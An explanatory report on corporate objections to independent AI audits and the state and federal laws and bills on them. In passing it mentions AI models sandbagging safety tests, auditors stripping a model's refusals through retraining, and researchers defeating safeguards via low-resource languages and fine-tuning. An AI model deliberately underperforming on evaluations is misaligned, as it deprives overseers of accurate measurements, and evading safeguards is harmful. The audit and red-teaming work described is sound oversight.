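# Why companies resist independent AI audits: trade secrets, reputation and the lack of a shared language for incidents

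## What an independent AI audit is and who requires one

An independent AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that developed it (the auditee), by an outside party that the company does not control. The auditor compares its findings with a criterion set beforehand, which may be a claim the company has made, its published safety plan, a technical standard or a statute. Some audits cover ordinary automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others cover the models of frontier developers, the few companies that build AI at or near the most capable level available.

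An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a system does or can do, for example by giving a chatbot five hundred dangerous requests and counting how many it answers. An audit usually includes evaluations, but the auditor also asks whether the company ran its tests before release, whether managers acted on the results, and whether staff follow the policy on the website. People use the terms loosely, though. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who should examine advanced AI, counts evaluations, inspections and monitoring all as auditing. It divides what is audited into the company's governance, its security and the model itself, and it divides the work into designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. Different parties can take different steps. The study found that public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps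 in American aviation. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

### Kinds of auditor

Internal auditors work for the developer. They know the product and usually have access to the records, but they answer to the management whose work they are checking. In a second arrangement, familiar from accounting, the developer selects or pays an outside firm. The developer neither selects nor pays a third group, in which Stein and colleagues include public bodies, government-appointed auditors, academics and civil-society groups. For a hiring tool, the three kinds of auditor might be the vendor's own quality team, a consultancy the vendor pays, and a university researcher who sends in invented résumés.

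According to Stein and colleagues, the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible than private firms, but private firms do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the client. They propose that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, which involve sensitive information, and that a private market under public oversight handle governance audits, security audits and simpler tests. They based this on a comparison of how nine existing audit regimes in high-risk industries divide the work. They did not measure which regimes caught more faults, so the proposal rests more on analogy than on results.

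In statutes, "independent" is often a weaker requirement than it is in this scheme. Several of the laws and bills described below let the company choose and pay its auditor, as long as the auditor has no financial stake in the company or meets a similar test.

### What an auditor can see

This section uses two examples. The first is an imaginary résumé screener that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The second is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text one small fragment (a "token") at a time.

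With **black-box access**, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. To test the résumé screener, the auditor can submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores. To test the language model, the auditor can send a long series of requests for help with a break-in and count the refusals. Anyone with a customer account can do much of this. The auditor learns how the system responded to the inputs tried, but has to guess why it responded that way and how it would respond to others.

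**Grey-box access** adds some intermediate information. The screener's vendor might disclose how much each résumé field contributed to the score, and the language model's developer might disclose the probability the model gave to each candidate for the next token. If two models both refuse a dangerous request, but one began its refusal with a probability of 99% and the other with 55%, a tester who reads only a single reply from each will think they are equally safe.

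**White-box access** gives an auditor access to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a particular input). An auditor of the screener could trace low scores to a penalty for gaps in employment, which may fall mostly on mothers. An auditor of the language model could retrain a copy until it stops refusing requests, then measure what a user who defeated the safeguards could get from it.

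Non-public documentation is separate from all of these and includes training records, logs, internal test results, governance papers and interviews with staff. Even a full copy of the weights won't show whether the screener's vendor ever checked its scores against how the people hired performed, or whether the language model failed a safety test the week before launch. An auditor who has every document but no access to the model has to take the company's measurements on trust.

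### Seeing and publishing

The right to inspect an AI system is separate from the right to publish the findings. A company can give an auditor access to its model weights and files under an agreement that forbids the auditor to publish anything. A researcher with a customer account sees very little but may be able to publish all of it.

Companies raise three objections to independent audits:

- Access endangers trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.
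- Published findings damage a company's reputation and give material to people who want to sue it.
- No agreed terms exist for describing incidents, their causes and their remedies, so readers may misunderstand a finding or compare things that are not alike.

The trade-secret objection is mainly about access. It applies to publication only where a report would reveal the secret, and redacting that information would partly address the problem. The worry about reputation is almost entirely about publication, since unpublished findings don't embarrass the company, though a court may later order their release. The lack of common terms matters most when findings are shared outside the company and unfamiliar readers have to interpret them.

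### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No American statute in force requires frontier developers to have their safety practices audited by an outside party. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, but it starts in 2028.

California came first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they handle specified high-risk situations. Developers must also publish a report on each new model. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the report must include whether the developer used third parties to assess risk, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

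New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with an audit requirement, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The governor's amendments brought the rest of the act close to California's SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes.

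The Illinois law, SB 315 or the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, dates from July 2026. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, notes that no other American jurisdiction makes AI labs have their safety practices audited by an independent third party. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and the audit duty a year later, on January 1, 2028, as the law firm Latham & Watkins sets out in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each year an outside auditor will check whether the developer keeps to its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the terms:

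- The auditor needs suitable expertise, must be free of specified conflicts of interest, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards.
- The report identifies material departures from what the statute requires and recommends improvements where appropriate.
- Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version, and gives the report to the state attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

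Such an audit measures a company largely against its own plan, so a developer with a modest plan may do better than one that promised more and fell short.

In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organizations, the term several American bills use for outside bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the campaign group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), which adds that Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The two California laws prepare for audits but leave it to other statutes to require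 them, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* overstates what they do. An earlier draft of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that some state statute already requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis.

The European Union relies more on the regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, but it does not require a yearly outside audit. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand access to the model, including its source code. A voluntary code of practice asks its signatories to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company searches and finds nobody qualified.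 The memo *AI Audits*, which compares the code with American state bills, treats these outside evaluations as the natural core of a single audit program for both continents. Most vendors of recruitment software, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, will be able to certify their own compliance once the duties for high-risk systems take effect. The EU's Digital Services Act does require yearly independent audits, but of very large online platforms and search engines.

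New York City has the best-known audit requirement for an ordinary AI system. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. The auditor doesn't have to inspect the model's inner workings, because the ratios can be calculated from records of who applied and who got through.

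### Bills before Congress and in California

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside check, depending on a company's size. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A developer counts as "large" if it has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. Such a developer would hire a third party every year to audit whether it had complied with its own framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to all records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the work, subject to security and confidentiality rules. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

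"Very large" developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce. This organization would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill defines that as reducing risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

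The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. In return, it would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The developer would still pick its verifier from among the license holders.

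LegiScan's legislative tracker entry, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the bill was introduced on July 23, 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress opens in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it passes, states could no longer impose new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind the clause targets.

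California legislators have proposed something more intrusive than a yearly visit. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026) presents as a strengthening of SB 53. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to accept "embedded evaluators" assigned by the state. Unlike the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the bill would take the choice of examiner away from the company. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, adds that it would lower the size threshold for covered models to 10²⁵ operations and that the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Federal law could still override such a requirement. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would for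 three years override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models.

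## The companies' case for limiting access and publication

BSA, a trade association of software companies, concludes in its 2024 policy paper *Enhancing AI Accountability* that lawmakers should not require third-party audits of AI until there are international consensus standards to audit against. It does not object to voluntary audits, and expects some companies to pay for them because they help commercially. If lawmakers do impose a requirement, BSA prefers impact assessments, in which a company's own staff examine a system's training data, testing and risks.

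Some of the same companies had already given their views to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a U.S. agency that asked in April 2023 how to hold AI developers accountable. The agency's summary of the replies, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), counts more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from people writing for themselves. BSA, Adobe, Workday, Salesforce and Intel wanted obligations to rise with the risk of the system. Some AI developers were open to further regulation. OpenAI considered a requirement to assess risks before release, Microsoft proposed licenses for foundation models (large general models on which others build), and Anthropic proposed confidential reporting of large training runs to regulators. Because commenters chose whether to respond, the replies show which arguments companies make but are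 a poor guide to how many companies hold them.

Imagining an auditor who inspects everything but publishes nothing helps separate companies' objections to access from their objections to publication.

### What a rival could do with the findings

The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret. A patent holder can sue imitators for years even though its invention is published. If a company relies on secrecy instead, it can sue the person who leaked its method, but competitors who read about the method in a public report can generally use it. For example, if a developer spent a hundred million dollars on failed experiments before finding an order for its training data that cut its computing bill by a third, one sentence in an audit report could give a rival the benefit.

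BSA argues that external audits force companies to share confidential information with third parties, which puts their intellectual property at risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details about computing resources and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and says that some other safety-related information could help malicious actors.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, but it had trouble describing some of the redactions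 without revealing what they covered.

The subject of that assessment made a conflict likely, because anyone judging how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research will want to know which tasks the AI does and how well, and so will a competitor who hopes to copy the result. A bias audit of a résumé screener poses much less of a problem, because a rival vendor could learn almost nothing about how to build a screener from selection rates for men and women. The trade-secret argument is therefore strongest for a few kinds of frontier audit, and companies weaken it when they apply it to every audit.

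Most of this danger would disappear if auditors published nothing, but some would remain because auditors change jobs and one firm may audit two competitors. Anthropic seems to worry more about publication. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, including customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. For the assessment of research speed, it could redact any non-public information.

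### Outsiders as a route for theft

A thief who can't break into a well-defended company may try its auditor instead. BSA warns that third parties may have weaker security than the company, and that a developer might have to hand over large amounts of consumers' personal data. For example, an auditor who recalculates the hiring tool's impact ratios from the original records needs each applicant's sex and race, so a breach at the audit firm would expose the data of people who have probably never heard of the firm.

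A secret is more likely to leak when more organizations hold it. Suppose each organization with a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independent of the others. If only the developer has a copy, the yearly risk is 2%. If four auditors also have copies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The 2% figure is invented, and real auditors may be much safer or much less safe than the developer.

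METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In the first, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, but it only worked for public models. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. The incidents support the companies' case insofar as they show that attackers are interested in evaluators, but neither involved an audit leaking a developer's secrets.

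The theft argument is about access, not publication, and it applies to government inspectors as much as to private firms. It is also about how to choose and equip auditors, and OpenAI now uses it that way rather than asking Congress to keep assessors out. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, prefers a federal requirement for technical assessments because federal policymakers could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, their security and their access to highly sensitive information.

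The risk also depends on whether data leaves the company's systems. BSA has in mind a company sending data to an outside firm, but METR's team works on laptops that Anthropic issued, which can keep the data on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic still has to trust the team's six members, as it has to trust its own employees.

### Misreading and lawsuits

Audit findings often need more explanation than a headline can give. If a language model gave dangerous help in 3 of 500 tests, a specialist would ask how the tester chose the requests. Three failures may be a good result if the requests were the hardest anyone could devise. A newspaper might report only that the model failed, and an investor might compare it with a rival's model that had no failures in 500 easier tests, making the company that accepted the harder test look worse.

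METR's account of its work at Anthropic gives some support to this worry. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. If specialists who have the records can't settle what they mean, a company may reasonably doubt that the public will do better. But redaction doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the evidence and leaves readers with only the conclusion, the part they are most likely to misread.

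A company may also have to hand over an unpublished audit report in a lawsuit. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery. Under the federal rules, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defense, as long as it is not privileged and the request is proportionate to the case. An audit report is especially useful to request because an expert has already found the fault, explained it and dated it.

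*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), a law-journal note in favor of compulsory audits, presents an example as a success, but the example also shows how an audit can help people sue the company. An auditor finds that an insurance company's AI system quotes higher premiums to people in certain parts of town because it uses old data, from a time when more young drivers lived there and more accidents were reported. The auditor draws up a plan to correct this and checks progress in later audits. A lawyer for the overcharged customers could use the audit records to prove what was wrong, when the insurer learned of it and how long the repair took.

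Companies can try to shield an investigation from disclosure by having their lawyers commission it, since American courts protect confidential communications with lawyers and material prepared for litigation, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the court found that the bank would have wanted much the same document for ordinary business reasons. A yearly audit required by law would be even harder to present as preparation for a lawsuit. A company may also lose the legal protection for documents if it shows them to an outsider, so it has a reason to withhold them even from an auditor who publishes nothing.

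The risk of discovery is a weaker argument against outside auditors than it first seems, because plaintiffs can demand internal test results and emails on the same terms. If the insurer's own analyst had found the problem with the premiums and written a memo about it, the customers' lawyer could ask for the memo. A company's risk in discovery comes from a written record of a known fault, whoever wrote it. An independent auditor makes such a record more likely and perhaps more convincing to a jury.

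BSA's paper mentions neither lawsuits nor damage to reputation. OpenAI linked testing to liability more openly in early 2025, when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, proposed that companies get protection from liability under state AI laws in return for voluntary testing of their models by a remodeled U.S. AI Safety Institute (Axios, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, 2025). By June 2026 the company's position had changed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, says liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility", although OpenAI still wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks.

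### Two auditors, two verdicts

Suppose a hiring tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 425 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio for women is 42.5% divided by 50%, or 0.85. One auditor applies the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from American employment regulators that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and clears the tool. A second auditor calculates that if the tool treated both groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times, and reports a problem. Both auditors did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree because nobody told them which test to use.

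BSA's central argument is that audits can't give reliable and repeatable results without comprehensive standards. It compares AI with finance, where American public companies must have their accounts audited against generally accepted accounting standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers the auditors, inspects their firms and disciplines those who break the rules. Accountants also have a professional duty to keep client information confidential. Security audits are mostly voluntary, but companies can use established standards such as ISO 27001, and some states give legal protection to those that comply. When BSA wrote, the international standard on how to conduct AI audits was still a draft.

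BSA also expected that only a small number of auditors would understand complex AI systems at first, which would make audits slow, and it pointed to a shortage of public test data and computing power. Auditing capacity may be growing for the most advanced systems. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic lists the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. But a handful of organizations working with the richest developers could not audit every vendor of hiring software.

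BSA could cite the NTIA in support, since the agency had written of a "current dearth of consensus technical standards" and concluded that "internal evaluations are more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations". Yet the same report recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems as needed and work with interested parties on guidelines for audits and auditors. Goodman wants the government to work on the standards whose absence BSA treats as a reason to wait.

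The history of financial auditing supports BSA's argument less than its comparison suggests. Much of the supervision of auditors came after audits were required, often following scandals. Congress created the accounting oversight board in 2002, almost seventy years after federal securities law first required audited accounts. Farley and Lansang expect something similar for AI. They agree with BSA that the lack of accepted standards weakens audits today, but they think a legal mandate and government oversight would create a competent profession. Nobody can test that prediction until a few laws like the one in Illinois have been in force for some years.

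The objection about standards applies to all audits, since unpublished findings can be wrong too, but publication makes it more serious. A company that receives a doubtful finding in private can argue with the auditor or ask for a second opinion, losing only time and money. If the finding is public, customers may act on it before anyone has checked it.

### The case for doing it in-house

In BSA's view, an impact assessment achieves much of what an audit would and costs less. Engineers have to consider whether the training data represent the people the system will affect, and other teams in the company get a document that helps them decide whether a risk needs more attention. The staff already know the product, and many companies have done similar assessments for privacy. They don't have to hire anyone or prepare for an auditor's visit.

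BSA worries especially about small and medium-sized companies, for which a compulsory audit could be a heavy cost. That concern is fair for a twenty-person firm that sells hiring software, but it is a weak objection to the current proposals for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of developers that spend heavily on AI, and Lehane also wants frontier rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

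Defenders of internal review can also argue that it is more candid. An engineer may write plainly in a memo to colleagues that nobody tested the résumé screener on older applicants, but check with a lawyer first, or leave it out, if an outside auditor is expected to read the memo. This argument is plausible, and it would apply even if the auditor published nothing. But BSA itself suggests that regulators should request impact assessments when they investigate a company. That weakens the argument, because anyone writing an assessment that may go to a regulator already has an outside reader in mind.

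Another weakness of relying on such requests is that a regulator generally makes them after something has raised its suspicions. A biased screening tool may go years without prompting a complaint, since rejected applicants rarely learn how it scored anyone else.

### How companies have changed position

OpenAI has shifted between supporting mandatory and voluntary oversight. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for independent audits and a licensing agency, as Axios recalled in 2025. By then the company was promoting its voluntary scheme. The June 2026 blueprint would again make oversight mandatory, requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they follow their safety requirements. Common standards would let one audit serve several jurisdictions.

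OpenAI's blueprint adds a second kind of check for developers above certain capability thresholds. Outside organizations would periodically carry out technical assessments of matters such as internal monitoring and model security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would certify these organizations and receive their findings. The public would get safety reports written by the companies and redacted to protect security and trade secrets. CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release. The developer would have to disclose the findings of that evaluation and say how it had responded, but CAISI could not block the release. OpenAI had thus largely accepted access for outsiders, but proposed that the most technical findings go to the government.

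On September 9, 2026, OpenAI endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on auditors that the governor later signed. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills on its list, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. In the same statement, OpenAI backed mandatory independent audits of companion chatbots that children use. Six days later, Lehane announced at a roundtable with lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, CBS News reported. He had told the bill's sponsors that OpenAI could support the independent verification organizations, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026). These outside bodies would judge whether a developer's safety practices are good enough, so OpenAI was accepting the more demanding of the bill's two checks.

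Critics have compared such statements with the company's political activity. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, an April 2026 Fortune article on an earlier OpenAI policy document, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the document's ideas on auditing and incident reporting were good. He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political committee that had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the committee's biggest donor.

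Anthropic voluntarily offered more than OpenAI did. Its June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, and the arrangement with METR followed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

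The day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

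Evaluators would need no license, however, and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If the government went to court to block a model, the judge would not have to defer to the evaluators' findings. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Under the draft as published, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so the gap that BSA gave as its main reason for opposing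 compulsory audits would remain.

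## The cases for deep independent access and for confidential oversight

Critics of the companies' position fall into two camps. One wants auditors to have deep access to a company and be free to tell the public what they find. The other wants companies to share their secrets with a trusted body, such as a professional auditor or a government agency, which would examine everything and publish little more than its conclusion. Both camps accept that some information about AI systems should stay secret, but they disagree about who should hold it and how much evidence the public needs before it can believe a verdict.

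### Why advocates want access to the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for deep access. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, an auditor might test a public chatbot for three weeks and find that it refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. But the company may also have an internal model without those safeguards, which its staff use every day, or its engineers may loosen one of the chatbot's filters a week after the audit. A model that is safe in conversation may do damage once another program strings dozens of its answers together into a long task. A thief who copies the weights from a badly guarded server can run the model without any of the filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two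 frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

To rule out such possibilities, an auditor needs to know which models exist, what the company has been running on its computers, how it guards them and who decides on releases. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as established auditing standards allow.

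They answer the trade-secret objection by noting that companies already share secrets with outsiders. Companies show sensitive information to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who are hired to break into a company's own systems. A company up for sale lets potential buyers see its confidential records, sometimes through a "clean team" whose members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give them a conflict of interest.

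These precedents support giving auditors access more strongly than they support publishing what auditors find. A prospective buyer publishes nothing about the target company's secrets, and a penetration tester usually reports only to the client. A financial auditor's opinion on a listed company is public, but the working papers behind it are not. Brundage and colleagues accept a similar arrangement, in which the full report would go to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator, while the public would get a summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and level of certainty.

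### Four levels of assurance

Readers of such a summary need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the developer's word. The developer might claim, for example, that its best model can't help anyone write new kinds of attack software, and that it has no stronger model in reserve.

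An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about a single system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, turn off its filters, read some internal information and interview key staff. The auditor might report finding no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks, but would have to take the company's word that no stronger model exists. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

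An **AAL-2** audit gives moderate assurance and takes months at least. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company divided its computing power, and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the tested model is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The audit can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it could still miss the stronger model because the auditor sees only samples and assumes they represent the rest.

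At **AAL-3**, or high assurance, the auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision. The auditor can compare the company's total computing capacity with its known uses to look for a gap large enough to hide a major training run. Someone other than the company has to fund the audit. The company could still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

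**AAL-4**, or very high assurance, is for readers who expect the company to cheat if it can, such as two rival governments checking an agreement on AI safety. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who reveal undeclared computing. They should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, unless the company hides them in a way nobody anticipated.

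Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The smallest developer that would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to that spending.

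Brundage and colleagues themselves call the levels preliminary sketches, and nobody yet knows how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit. Several of them work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and would gain business if companies adopted the plan.

### What auditors say gets in their way

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) asked people in the AI auditing field what obstacles they face. They identified 438 people at 189 organizations, received 152 survey responses and held ten interviews with leading practitioners. Only 56 of the 152 respondents had worked on an audit themselves, and many of the others were researchers or advocates.

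Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed lawyers for the unwillingness. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that company lawyers blocked even internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm". Her account fits the fear of discovery in lawsuits, and it suggests that some companies respond by choosing not to look for harm.

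The survey also asked 43 auditors what they needed and did not get:

| Unmet need | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to address problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before release | 53% |
| Access to reports of harm after release | 42% |
| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Ability to publish a report | 37% |
| Access to the system's technical inputs | 35% |
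| Access to the people who build or deploy the system | 23% |

More auditors complained that companies would not commit to fixing problems than complained about secrecy, and 80% had recommended changes that companies never made. Better access would not solve that problem, but publishing audit findings might, if embarrassment gets a company to act. 89% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that companies ignore ethical problems with AI until they face public pressure, though this is what people in the field believe and companies may behave differently.

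Access varied widely by type of auditor. Of the auditors working under contract, 58% lacked the data or technical access they needed, as did half of those with no tie to the company. None of the internal auditors had this problem. The contractors often could not publish their findings either. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said that clients "simply won't hire me" if she demands disclosure. Her firm audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

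Costanza-Chock and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to disclose key results, so that they can't choose an auditor who will keep quiet. Of all respondents, 82% supported some form of compulsory disclosure, with 42% wanting the full code, methods and results and 39% only the key metrics. Costanza-Chock and colleagues concede that competitors or malicious people could sometimes exploit a fully public audit. They leave open whether audits should be public, like restaurant inspections, or sit in a database that approved people can consult on request, as airline safety audits do.

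The survey is a better guide to hiring tools and similar products than to frontier developers. It came out before ChatGPT, most respondents were in the United States or Europe, and it records the auditors' side of the dispute.

### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

Some people who find faults in AI systems have no contract with the company. To learn whether a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm, a researcher has to ask it for them, which may break the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Many researchers need the same account for their other work, so the risk of suspension can be enough to make them choose less sensitive topics. The paper draws partly on informal discussions among the research team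 and their colleagues, which are evidence that researchers fear suspension but not of how often it happens.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* proposes that companies make two promises, known as safe harbors. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher's dangerous request from a criminal's, universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. The paper covers the policies of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection.

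Some companies run access programs for selected researchers. Longpre and colleagues object that admission can depend on knowing someone at the company, and that companies may favor people who share their views. Uninvited researchers have found faults that matter to the companies themselves. Some showed that safeguards could fail when users wrote in languages with little training data. Others removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through a service the developer offers to customers.

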